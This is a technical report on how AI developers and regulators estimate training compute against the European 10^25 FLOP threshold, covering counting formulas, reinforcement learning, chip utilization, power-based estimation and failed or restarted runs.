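Estimating compute from the parameter count can greatly underestimate the FLOP of an image model. Many image models use *convolution*, which slides a small filter across the picture and applies the same parameters at every position. A typical layer might have 36,864 parameters and apply them at each of the 50,176 points of a 224-by-224 image. That takes 3.7 billion operations in the forward pass, but counting two operations per parameter would give only about 74,000. The developer has to count operations layer by layer, using the size of the image. The same problem arises with convolution over a sound recording, where the count depends on the recording's length.

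The shortcut works again when a transformer splits the image or recording into pieces and treats each piece as a token, as long as D includes those pieces. If a developer trains separate models for text and images and then joins them, Erben and colleagues would add the models' totals. The European Commission's worked examples include one image generator, whose training compute it estimated from chip-hours instead.

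### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning causes the most trouble for this calculation in practice. In this stage the model attempts problems, the attempts are scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model has to generate the text it trains on, which takes a forward pass for every token. If D counts only the tokens used for the updates, 6ND omits the compute used to generate the text.

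Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, taught small language models to play chess and published a full FLOP count for GRPO, a popular method in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how their scores compare. Generating the attempts takes 2N FLOP per token. The reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model, then processes them, which takes another 2N, so that training can keep the new model from drifting too far from it. The update takes the usual 6N.

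Suppose that after the main training, the developer of the example run has the model attempt 5 million problems 32 times each. If a problem and an attempt together average 5,000 tokens, the total is 8×10^11 tokens.

| Step | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the attempts | 2 | 2.4×10^23 |
| Reference model reads them | 2 | 2.4×10^23 |
| Training updates the model | 6 | 7.2×10^23 |
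| **Total** | **10** | **1.2×10^24** |

The shortcut gives 7.2×10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning and 9.7×10^24 for the model in total, which is under the European threshold of 10^25. The full count gives a total of 1.02×10^25, which is over it. Without a reference model, the full count would be 9.96×10^24. That rounds to 1.0×10^25 at the two significant figures the Commission asks for in a notification, so the gap below the threshold is too small for a developer to rely on.

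The 10N figure is not standard either. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also arrives at 10N for GRPO, but without a reference model. Its extra 2N comes from a second pass over the model's own attempts to recalculate their probabilities. A run with both a reference model and this second pass would use 12N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the parameters and never runs a backward pass. It uses only 2N per token, so 6ND would triple the true figure.

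The gap widens when the developer discards attempts. If all the attempts at a problem get the same score, GRPO has nothing to learn from them, and many developers drop them before the update. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that in one such setup, with an 8-billion-parameter model, 89% of the FLOP went into generating attempts and 11% into training. That implies about 24 tokens processed during generation for every token used in an update. Applying 6ND to the training tokens alone would therefore capture only 11% of the FLOP. Rejected samples count under the European rule, which suggests that the declared figure should include all of the FLOP.

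Scoring the model's attempts also uses compute. A simple rule, such as checking whether the final answer is right, uses almost none, but a reward model has to read every attempt. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared the two on a model with 3 billion parameters. In the best runs, updates took about 72% of the compute with rule-based scoring and about 44% with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a reward model but does not mention the compute used to run one. Erben and colleagues would count it, and that seems right, since the scores depend on what the model has just written and feed directly into the next update.

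Updates take anywhere from 11% to 72% of the total FLOP in reinforcement learning, so no fixed multiplier can convert the number of training tokens into that total. The developer has to record the tokens at each step. Wilhelm and Kao recommend publishing the total and how it divides among writing, updating and scoring. A regulator would need the same breakdown to check the total.

Reinforcement learning used to take too little compute to matter in this calculation. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had taken a fifth as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Epoch also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. A fifth of the example run's main training would be 1.8×10^24 FLOP, more than enough to put the run over the threshold.

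### Low-precision arithmetic

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, even though halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed and loses some accuracy. Epoch AI does the same in its database, as do Erben and colleagues in the measuring guidance at the end of their study. Erben and colleagues argue that of two models trained with the same number of operations, the one trained at higher precision is only marginally better. Precision can therefore be ignored if the count is meant to indicate capability.

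The same study, however, suggests that the formula could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND for BitNet, a design that stores each weight in a single bit and so replaces most multiplications with additions. For the example run, that would reduce the total from 9.0×10^24 FLOP to 2.4×10^23, so a developer could do about 37 times as much training before reaching the threshold.

The 0.16 is not a valid count of operations, because it is derived from energy use. A footnote divides 6 by 38 on the grounds that one-bit arithmetic takes about 38 times less energy than 16-bit arithmetic, but using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. The footnote also describes the result as a formula for inference (running a finished model), whereas one-bit models usually keep a more precise copy of their weights during training so that small adjustments are not lost. In the same passage,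 the study recommends calculating the operations actually performed, which would give a much smaller discount. Removing every multiplication from the forward pass, for instance, would reduce the 6 to 5.

Equal counting relies on evidence that precision hardly matters, but that evidence comes from comparing 32-bit with 16-bit training and may not extend to one bit. The Commission's rule also covers all levels of floating-point precision without mentioning integer arithmetic, which some low-precision methods use. The American laws count integer operations too.

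### What the developer knows, and when

An outsider can do the DeepSeek-V3 calculation because DeepSeek published the inputs. Many developers of leading models do not publish theirs. The number of active parameters, the number of tokens, the mix of text lengths and the amount of text generated for reinforcement learning all reveal something about how a company builds its models. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. Epoch AI's top grade for figures in its database, "Confident", means that the true value probably lies within a factor of three of the estimate.

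A regulator with access to the documentation can make a much better estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers supply a formula for each phase of training, linked to records of the model's design and data. Software called a FLOP profiler can do part of the calculation by counting operations directly from the model's architecture, which would resolve most disagreements about how to count attention and active parameters.

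The result also depends on when the calculation is made. The European Commission expects providers to estimate compute before the main training run starts, since by then they have planned the run and set aside the chips. If the estimate is under the threshold, the Commission expects them to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. At the planning stage, N is mostly fixed, but D may still change. The developer may add data because the model is still improving, or stop early because it isn't. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to predict because the length of the attempts depends on how the model behaves.

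After training, the developer can replace these guesses with records. The count in *Divergent Paths* used exact generation figures, which the training software had logged for every attempt. The number of operations per token still comes from a formula, so the later figure is still calculated rather than measured, but its largest uncertainties are gone. This makes it the better figure to compare with chip logs. The example run would cross 10^25 FLOP at 11.1 trillion tokens. A developer that planned for 10 trillion tokens could honestly declare 9.0×10^24 FLOP, then train on 12 trillion, in which case the chips would have done 1.1×10^25 FLOP of useful training.

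## Converting chip logs into FLOP: the utilization gap

To turn a chip log into FLOP, the European Commission's guidelines use the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the chips' average utilization, as a fraction of that peak. (N counts chips here, whereas in 6ND it counts parameters.) If the number of chips changes partway through, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. A log of chip-hours already combines N and L, so the conversion needs only a multiplication by 3,600, a peak speed from the manufacturer's datasheet and a value for U.

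Most of the uncertainty comes from U, the fraction of peak performance the chips achieve, because it can't be determined from chip-hours alone. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips ran at 50% of peak, which gives 6.5×10^23 FLOP. But engineers at NVIDIA found an average of about 25% across 608 training jobs in 2025, and at that rate the same log would give 3.3×10^23 FLOP.

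### Allocated, busy or calculating

A log can record how long a chip was allocated to a user, how long it was busy, or how many operations it executed. These measures give three different figures for the same run.

Allocated time is what a cloud company bills for. In the example run it comes to 7.8 million chip-hours, 300,000 of them idle.

Monitoring tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi show busy time as a percentage labelled "GPU utilization". As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains, this is the share of time in which the chip is running any program. A chip that has started a calculation and is waiting for data from memory, or for a result from another chip, still counts as busy. The percentage can therefore stay near 100% while the chip does a small fraction of the arithmetic it could do.

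If the chips in the example run showed 100% whenever they were not idle, the average over the whole log would be 96%. Using that for U would give 2.7×10^25 FLOP, three times the declared figure. This mistake is easy to make because the guidelines describe U as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation", which is almost exactly the label on the screen. Erben and colleagues define it as the percentage of theoretical peak speed achieved, which is the correct value for the formula.

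Counting operations requires the chip's internal performance counters. An engineer can read them with a profiler, a tool that examines a program in detail as it runs. *TokenJoule* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use, profiled 151 runs on A100 and H100 chips and recorded the matrix operations the chips actually issued. Its formulas predicted these counts and the amount of data moved with an average error of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100. But profilers slow the job down, so they suit spot checks better than a two-month training run.

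Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a cheaper method that NVIDIA uses on its own clusters. It reads two values from each chip every 30 seconds: the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active, and the speed of the clock. Then

utilization = share of cycles active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

A chip whose tensor cores are active in half of all cycles, with the clock at 80% of its maximum, is running at 40% of peak. Multiplying that percentage by the chip's peak speed and the running time gives an estimate of the operations executed. The method requires no changes to the training software and no knowledge of the model. It ignores arithmetic done outside the tensor cores, but matrix multiplications make up about 99.8% of the arithmetic in a typical transformer layer.

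These counters include some operations that no formula based on the model would count. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks, called tiles, and pad incomplete ones with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding added 2–3% on average for large matrices whose dimensions suited the hardware, and up to about 12% for those whose dimensions did not.

### Model utilization and hardware utilization

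Engineers use two measures of utilization, which differ in the operations they count. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) sets out both, following Google's paper on its PaLM model:

- **Model FLOP utilization (MFU)** counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, however the software carries them out.
- **Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU)** counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones.

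Both divide by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. A developer can work out MFU from the training speed:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s.

The example run processed 10 trillion tokens in 6.25 million productive chip-hours, or about 444 tokens per second on each chip. Each token takes 6 FLOP for each of the model's 150 billion parameters, or 9×10^11 FLOP, so each chip did 4×10^14 FLOP/s of useful work. The chip's peak is 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes the MFU 40%.

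At peak speed, the chips would have performed 2.25×10^25 FLOP during the productive hours. Multiplying that by the 40% MFU gives 9.0×10^24, the declared figure. But the developer used the architecture-based formula to calculate the MFU, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the declared figure than it appears.

An MFU will also be wrong if that formula is wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best in NVIDIA's fleet, while the chips' counters showed 26%. The model was a mixture-of-experts design that compressed its data to a quarter of the usual width before passing it to the experts, but the training software had calculated the experts' work at full width. Correcting the formula lowered the MFU to 18%. A second error in the same software, which treated several kinds of layer as identical, produced an MFU of 25% when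 the counters showed 16%. NVIDIA's own engineers made these mistakes honestly, and a developer who used the same formula in a declaration would have repeated them.

The formula for long texts causes a smaller problem of the same kind. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives PaLM's version as 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, plus 12 × layers × width × text length for attention. Like Epoch AI's formula, it counts twice as many FLOP for attention as Kaplan and colleagues do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, uses the same formula. With texts of 8,192 tokens, this formula would raise the example run's MFU from 40% to 44%, although the chips do the same work. Developers who report an MFU should therefore also report the FLOP per token used to calculate it.

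### Recomputation

The difference between MFU and HFU comes mainly from recomputation. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory. Under *full recomputation*, the software keeps only the inputs to each layer or group of layers and reruns that part of the forward pass when the backward pass reaches it.

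A second forward pass takes another 2 operations per parameter per token, so the chips execute 8ND instead of 6ND. In the example run, that would be

8 × (1.5×10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

Over the productive hours, HFU is 53% and MFU is still 40%. The Commission lets a provider leave out recomputation, so the provider would subtract 3.0×10^24 FLOP from the operations executed, leaving 9.0×10^24.

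The size of the deduction depends on how much the software recomputes. *Reducing Activation Recomputation* proposed repeating only the part of the attention step that takes up a lot of memory but needs little arithmetic. For GPT-3, which trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, this *selective recomputation* saved 70% of the memory used for activations and added only 2.7% to the FLOP. The overhead grows with text length, and the paper gives it as roughly text length ÷ (6 × model width). The example model has the same width as GPT-3, so on texts of 8,192 tokens selective recomputation would add about 11%, which is enough to matter for a run 10% below the threshold.

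Pedersen and colleagues describe a case of full recomputation. A model for generating realistic video, trained on 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, had a reported MFU of 26%, while the counters showed 34%. The training formula had left out recomputation, and the figure rose to 33% when the engineers added it. Pedersen and colleagues call this correcting the MFU, but under the definitions above, the original 26% was the MFU and the 33% is an HFU. Even specialists at NVIDIA use the terms loosely, so a regulator can't assume that a figure labelled "MFU" excludes recomputation.

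The regulator cannot tell from counters alone how much to deduct. The same 1.2×10^25 executed operations could come from training the example model on 10 trillion tokens with full recomputation, or on 13.3 trillion tokens with none. The second run would be well over the European threshold. To tell the two runs apart, the regulator needs the training software's settings or the number of tokens.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

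A chip does not reach its advertised peak even when it only multiplies large matrices. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a best measured speed of 280 trillion FLOP/s on an A100, or 90% of its rated 312 trillion, and cites an NVIDIA benchmark in which a GH200 reached 82%. Heat and power are part of the reason. The rated peak assumes the fastest clock speed, but the chip slows its clock when it draws too much power. Pedersen and colleagues ran continuous matrix multiplications on an H100 and measured an average clock speed of 1,352 MHz, compared with the 1,830 MHz used to calculate its rated peak. At 1,352 MHz, the chip could reach no more than 74% of peak, even with its tensor cores active in every cycle.

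Training a large model lowers utilization further. Data has to move between the chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits, and the circuits sit idle when it arrives too slowly. The problem is worst when a model generates text, as in reinforcement learning, because the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, generating text with a large mixture-of-experts model leaves most of a GPU's computing power unused.

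Chips also have to exchange results, since each holds only part of the model or trains its own copy on part of the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead at 10–15% on 64 GPUs for one common method, and warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because messages have to cross a congested network. On one job with 256 H100s, Pedersen and colleagues traced poor utilization to a debugging option left on by mistake, which made the chips run extra checks with each other at every exchange. Switching it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

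Chips also spend time waiting. Some layers need more arithmetic than others, so chips with a light share of the model finish early and wait for the rest. Record-keeping can hold up thousands of chips too. On about 6,000 GPUs, Reflection's engineers found that collecting statistics on the model's health took around 15 seconds per training step, until they rewrote the software and cut it to about one second. Hardware failures cause further delays.

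This lost time doesn't reduce the arithmetic that training requires. A developer with a badly tuned cluster uses more chip-hours for the same training, so a high chip-hour count alone is weak evidence of a large run.

### What utilization developers report

Published figures vary widely, and recent ones tend to be lower than those from a few years ago.

| Source | Chips | Reported MFU |
|---|---|---|
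| *Reducing Activation Recomputation* (2022) | 8 to 512 A100s | 41.5% to 56.3% |
| Erben and colleagues (2025) | Various | Typically 20% to 60% |
| Pedersen and colleagues (jobs from 2025) | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25.1% on average |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | B300s | 21% in steady operation, 18% averaged over all executed steps |

The 2022 utilization figures are high partly because they come from short, carefully tuned benchmarks. One model's MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2% when the number of chips rose eightfold to 2,240. High utilization is also harder to reach on newer chips. Reflection measured Beam's utilization against a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, about seven times that of an A100, and a chip that calculates seven times as fast must receive data seven times as fast to stay equally busy.

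*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to aim for more than 40%. Pedersen and colleagues say 35–50% is considered healthy, although their own fleet averaged about 20% over a two-week review. The example run's 40% is therefore good by current standards but plausible.

A regulator needs utilization measurements from the run in question, because typical values vary too much to substitute for them. The example run's productive hours would have yielded 4.1×10^24 FLOP at Beam's 18% utilization and 1.27×10^25 FLOP at the 56.3% from 2022. These results differ by a factor of three and lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

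The utilization figure also has to cover the same period as the hours it is multiplied by. Beam's steady-state figure is a sixth higher than its average over all executed steps, so multiplying the steady-state figure by the hours for all those steps would overstate the total by a sixth.

Reinforcement learning makes this conversion harder because one group of chips generates attempts while another updates the model. *ThunderSync* (2026), a study of how to speed up this kind of training, reports an MFU for the updating chips alone. The calculation includes the time those chips spend waiting for new attempts but leaves out the operations and capacity of the generating chips. In Reflection's largest reinforcement learning job for Beam, the generating chips made up about 80% of the job's resources. An MFU calculated this way would describe only the remaining 20% or so, and applying it to every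 chip in the log would be little better than guessing.

### How the choice of record moves the example run across the threshold

Suppose the example run used full recomputation. Its log could then support any of the following totals.

| Record used | Chip-hours | Utilization | FLOP | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive hours, required operations only | 6.25 million | 40% (MFU) | 9.0×10^24 | Below |
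| Productive hours, all operations executed | 6.25 million | 53% (HFU) | 1.2×10^25 | Above |
| All allocated hours, at the productive hours' MFU | 7.8 million | 40% | 1.12×10^25 | Above |
| All allocated hours, at the percentage on the monitoring screen | 7.8 million | 96% | 2.7×10^25 | Above |

Only the 9.0×10^24 in the top row measures the same thing as the declared figure. The 1.2×10^25 is a correct count, but it includes recomputation, which the declared figure leaves out. The 2.7×10^25 is wrong because it treats all the time the chips were busy as time spent calculating.

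The 1.12×10^25 is the most tempting error, because both of its inputs are true. The chips were allocated for 7.8 million hours, and the MFU was 40%. But the 40% is an average over the productive hours only. Applying it to the whole log credits the idle chips with 4.3×10^23 FLOP they never performed, and treats evaluations as if they were training. If the developer spreads the useful work over all 7.8 million hours, the MFU falls to 32%, and multiplying by that returns 9.0×10^24. (The log also contains redone steps and an abandoned branch, which did involve real training. Whether they count is a legal matter that no utilization figure can settle.)

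A regulator who receives a single utilization percentage should therefore find out which hours it covers and whether it includes recomputation. In this run, either answer can change the result by more than the 10% that separates the declared figure from the threshold.

In the 608 jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, MFU averaged 25.0% according to hardware counters and 25.1% according to the developers' own training software. The averages match because errors in both directions cancel out. For a single job, the two measurements differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, a quarter of the typical utilization. They agreed better on large jobs, differing by less than 5 points on average for jobs with 768 or more GPUs and by no more than 1 point on average during a month of training on 6,144 GB200s. This is encouraging, because the runs that matter to a regulator are large. However,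 NVIDIA was measuring its own chips, and nobody had a reason to mislead it.

### Errors in the peak speed

Manufacturers publish several peak speeds for a chip, and using the wrong one in the formula can double the result.

The number format matters most. An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,978 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, so H and U have to use the same format. If the example run's developer measured an MFU of 40% against the 16-bit peak and the regulator multiplied it by the 8-bit peak, the total would be 1.8×10^25 FLOP, twice what the chips performed.

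On the 6,144-chip run, Pedersen and colleagues saw how much MFU depends on the peak throughput used as the reference. While looking for faults, the engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit alone. The chips still performed about as many operations per second, but the reported MFU rose because the 16-bit peak is lower.

For a run that mixes formats, they divide the total FLOP by the time the chips would have needed at peak speed in each format:

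effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum of (FLOP in each format ÷ peak for that format).

If an H100 does half its operations in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, its effective peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. A simple average of the two peak speeds gives 1,484 trillion, which is 12.5% too high, because the chip spends twice as long on the 16-bit half. When several models run on the same chip at different precisions, existing tools can't measure the utilization of each one. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smallest format in that case, and accept that this may overestimate the total.

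Another doubling comes from *structured sparsity*, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications when half the parameters in each small group are zero. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that manufacturers' headline speeds usually assume this feature, which makes them roughly double the speeds for ordinary, or *dense*, arithmetic. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are often quoted at 18–20 quadrillion FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, but the dense figure is about half that. Calculations for a run that does not use sparsity need the dense figure, which may appear only in a footnote to the datasheet.

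Using the wrong clock speed can cause a smaller error. The H100's general circuits can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats common in training. Calculating the peak from the faster clock would give 1,070 trillion FLOP/s instead of 989 trillion, which is 8% too high. At the same 40% utilization, the example run's total would rise from 9.0×10^24 to 9.7×10^24 FLOP.

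For clusters with more than one type of chip, the Commission's guidelines average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. That works if every type achieves the same utilization. Suppose half the chips have a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and run at 30% of it, while the other half have a peak of 300 trillion and run at 50%. A fast chip and a slow one together achieve 450 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying their average peak by their average utilization gives 520 trillion for the pair, which is 16% too high. It is safer to calculate the FLOP separately for each number format on each type of chip, then add the results.

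### Estimating FLOP from electrical power

All these methods depend on the developer's figures or on counters inside the chip. A research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tried to estimate training FLOP from outside signals, mainly the power a chip draws, without looking at the training code. The basic method is to measure the energy used above the idle level, subtract the energy used to move data and run the rest of the machine, and divide the remainder by the energy needed per operation. The researcher set the constants in this calculation using training jobs with a known FLOP count, then tested the estimator on different jobs.

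The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an NVIDIA GPU. A script trained small transformers on random tokens, with 26 combinations of model size, text length and other settings. The researcher kept the 21 that held the GPU busy at least 80% of the time. He or she then split these at random 200 times, each time using 14 to calibrate the estimator and 7 to test it. The estimates were off by 4.5% on average, with almost no tendency to run high or low, but 59% of the splits included at least one job with an error above 10%.

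The second experiment used two V100s, data-centre chips several generations old, joined by a fast link. This time 88 combinations passed the 80% test, and the researcher ran each one ten times. The original method, using power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network trained on all the signals reduced it to 10.4%. The result for power alone is useful because a meter on the power supply is much easier to install than a tap on the links between chips.

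An error of up to 10.4% on the example run would give an estimate between 8.1×10^24 and 9.9×10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. But 10.4% is the median error, so half the errors were larger.

The researcher then played a developer trying to cheat, with a limit of twice the usual GPU time. Pausing a job for six seconds at three points made the monitor record it as four separate jobs. An inspector could add the pieces back together, but an automatic check on the size of each job would miss them. Very short pauses between steps did not work, and neither did limiting the chips' power. Changing the model's settings distorted the estimates more, especially increasing the number of texts processed at once. Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low, which would make a run of 1.5×10^25 FLOP appear to be 8.9×10^24. The neural network,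 the most accurate method on ordinary jobs, was the easiest to deceive.

These tests were much simpler than a real training run. The models were tiny, and two linked chips have no delays from a data-centre network. Each experiment used a single number format, 32-bit on the Jetson and 16-bit on the V100s, whereas a large run may switch between several that need different amounts of energy per operation. One person built the estimator and attacked it, so a team with more time and money at stake might find better ways to cheat. The method also needs fresh calibration for each type of hardware. Neither experiment varied the amount of recomputation, and a power meter can't distinguish a repeated forward pass from a new one. At best, then, the method estimates the operations executed, and somebody still has to work out how many of them count.

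## Interrupted, restarted and abandoned runs

Of the 7.8 million chip-hours in the example run's log, 1.15 million went on failures and changes of plan rather than on producing or testing the released model. Hours like these can have several causes, which involve very different amounts of arithmetic:

- **Idle chips after a failure.** Chips wait while software or engineers find the fault and restart the job. They use up chip-hours but perform almost no FLOP. The example log has 300,000 idle hours.
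- **Redone steps.** A failure wipes out the latest stretch of training, and the chips do it again. At the run's MFU of 40%, the 250,000 hours in the log come to 3.6×10^23 FLOP.
- **An abandoned branch.** The developer takes the final run in one direction, then goes back and tries another. The 600,000 hours here come to 8.6×10^23 FLOP.
- **Earlier experiments.** Before the final run, the developer trains other models, mostly smaller, to find out what works. These usually appear in separate logs, and the example log contains none.

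### Saving and restoring a run

The chips in a large training run work in lockstep, so one failed chip can stop the whole job. To avoid starting over, the software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the parameters and everything else needed to resume, such as the running averages that help determine the size of each adjustment. After a failure, the software loads the latest checkpoint onto working chips and continues from there, losing any work done since that checkpoint.

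*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, documents this cycle on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips, 480 of which trained a model with 102 billion parameters. During the main phase of training, the software saved a checkpoint of about 1.3 terabytes every 133.5 minutes, which took about 18 seconds. Restarting was much slower because loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average. Larger clusters are also delayed by setting up communication among GPUs, which took 1,000 seconds in a case with 2,048 GPUs cited in *FFTrainer* (2025).

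### How much work a failure destroys

Let T be the time between checkpoints and M the average time between failures. A failure that strikes at a random moment comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of training. With one failure every M hours, the share of running time lost is

lost share = T ÷ (2M).

Lablup's cluster failed once every 56.2 hours on average. With T at 133.5 minutes, the formula predicts a loss of 2.0%. The 23 runs that ended abnormally actually lost a total of 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of 1,294 hours of training. The failures were not entirely random, since operators stopped some of the runs shortly after a save.

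Saving more often reduces the loss but takes time. If each save takes δ, the total cost is δ/T + T/(2M), which is lowest when

T = √(2δM).

Engineers call this the Young/Daly model. For Lablup's main phase, it gives an interval of about 45 minutes between saves, a third of the interval the engineers used. In a later phase they saved every 81.5 minutes, and the total overhead fell to 1.8%, close to the theoretical minimum.

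Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Lablup reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. This works out to one every 3.1 hours, or about 50,000 chip-hours per interruption. Lablup's own cluster averaged about 27,000 chip-hours per failure. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half-hour, the same figure Erben and colleagues give. The table uses these rates to calculate the share of running time lost.

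| Cluster | Time between failures | Lost, saving every 40 minutes | Lost, saving every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 480 chips in training | 56.2 hours | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Example run, 5,000 chips at Meta's rate | 10 hours | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 3.1 hours | 11% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 chips at Meta's rate | 0.5 hours | Formula fails | 8% |

The formula works only when T is much shorter than M. On 100,000 chips, a run that saved every 40 minutes would reach its next checkpoint only about a quarter of the time.

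Developers of the largest models therefore have to save very often or find another way to recover. Google's PaLM run took snapshots in memory every 10 minutes, according to *GoCkpt* (2025). *PHOENIX* (2026) proposes swapping in replacement hardware while the job continues, so that the run loses at most one step per failure. It compares this with an older method, Bamboo, which loses no steps because chips do redundant work throughout the run. That redundant work would raise the count of executed operations even when there are no failures.

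### What developers have reported

Failures have long interrupted large training runs. *GoCkpt* describes one run that restarted more than 105 times and never ran for more than 2.8 days without stopping. It apparently trained OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022 along with its engineers' logbook.

Estimates of the time lost to interruptions vary widely. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that interruptions reduced Llama 3's MFU by only 1%. If that means 1% of the run's useful work, each interruption lost less than two minutes, including the wait and the redone steps. Even if MFU fell by one percentage point from 40%, the loss per interruption would be less than five minutes. Lablup's cluster needed 33 minutes just to reload, which would take up 18% of the time on a cluster that failed every 3.1 hours. Meta may have recovered much faster than Lablup, but 1% looks like the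 low end of what a regulator should expect, and it should not become a standard allowance.

ByteDance traced 56% of failures in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs to hardware inside individual machines, with memory errors the most common type. Software inside the machines accounted for another 28%. Some faults only slow a chip down, and the other chips then have to wait for it. Lablup cites a study of production clusters in which slow components of all kinds affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours.

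Engineers also stop runs on purpose. *MoFa* (2025), a study of how to predict training performance, lists numerical errors and changes of settings among the causes of interruptions. Such interruptions make it harder to distinguish redone steps from abandoned branches. Suppose a run goes wrong on Tuesday, and the engineers return to Monday's checkpoint and continue with gentler settings. The chips then repeat Tuesday's part of the training, but with different settings. It is more accurate to call the discarded day a short abandoned branch, because the engineers learned something from it about how to train the model, which they usually don't after a crash.

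### Checking a claim about redone steps

A developer whose log contains too many FLOP could explain away the excess by mislabeling some productive training as redone steps. The chips' counters would not reveal this, because a redone step involves the same arithmetic as a new one.

The training software's step numbers also help, because they jump backwards after a restart and the chips then repeat the same steps. Lablup found a way to estimate losses without these numbers. Every checkpoint sent a burst of data to the storage system, so Lablup could estimate how much training was lost from the time between the last burst and the end of the run. The cluster's monitoring system recorded these bursts every 30 seconds, independently of the training software.

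Failure rates also provide a rough check. At Meta's rate, the example run would have had about 156 interruptions. Its 250,000 redone chip-hours would equal 19 minutes of the whole cluster's time per interruption, as expected if the developer saved about every 38 minutes. The 300,000 idle chip-hours would allow 23 minutes for each restart, and both figures are plausible. If the developer had saved every 40 minutes and claimed a million chip-hours of redone steps, the cluster would have had to fail 600 times, about four times Meta's rate. A new or badly run cluster might be that unreliable, but the developer should be able to show when the failures happened.

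GPU error codes can confirm only some failures. Lablup recorded 17 failures and other incidents over 55 days, and only 10 came with an error code from the GPU driver. The rest included unreachable machines and poor performance. A regulator that accepted only failures with an error code would reject many real ones.

The developer has to report idle time and redone steps separately, because a summary figure for reliability does not distinguish between them. *LayerCheck* (2026), for example, uses the *effective training time ratio*, which divides the time spent on useful training by the total time spent on training, saving and recovery. If recovery includes redone steps, the example run's ratio is 6.25 ÷ 6.80, or 92%. The remaining 550,000 chip-hours could represent no FLOP if the chips were idle, or 7.9×10^23 FLOP if they were repeating work.

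### Whether redone steps count

Counting redone steps raises the example run's total from 9.0×10^24 to 9.36×10^24 FLOP. That is still below the European threshold, but the same 4% increase would push a run of 9.7×10^24 over it.

The European Commission's guidelines do not mention redone steps. Read literally, two of their three formulas would count them, and the third is unclear. One multiplies the operations in each full pass by the number of passes "made during training", which would include passes that a crash later wiped out. The hardware formula uses the total time the chips were in use, which would include them too. In 6ND, D is the number of tokens "used for training", and it isn't clear whether a token counts twice when the run has to process it again after a crash. (Deliberate repeats do count, but they affect the finished model.)

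These formulas come from the part of the guidelines on how to estimate compute, but the part on what to estimate is a better guide. It requires providers to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including anything that contributed directly to updating its parameters. The lost steps did update the parameters, but the crash destroyed those updates and the released model contains none of them. The explicit exclusion of recomputation also supports leaving these steps out, because recomputation repeats arithmetic without making the model more capable. A provider can therefore reasonably exclude the lost steps, which used the same number of FLOP as their repeats.

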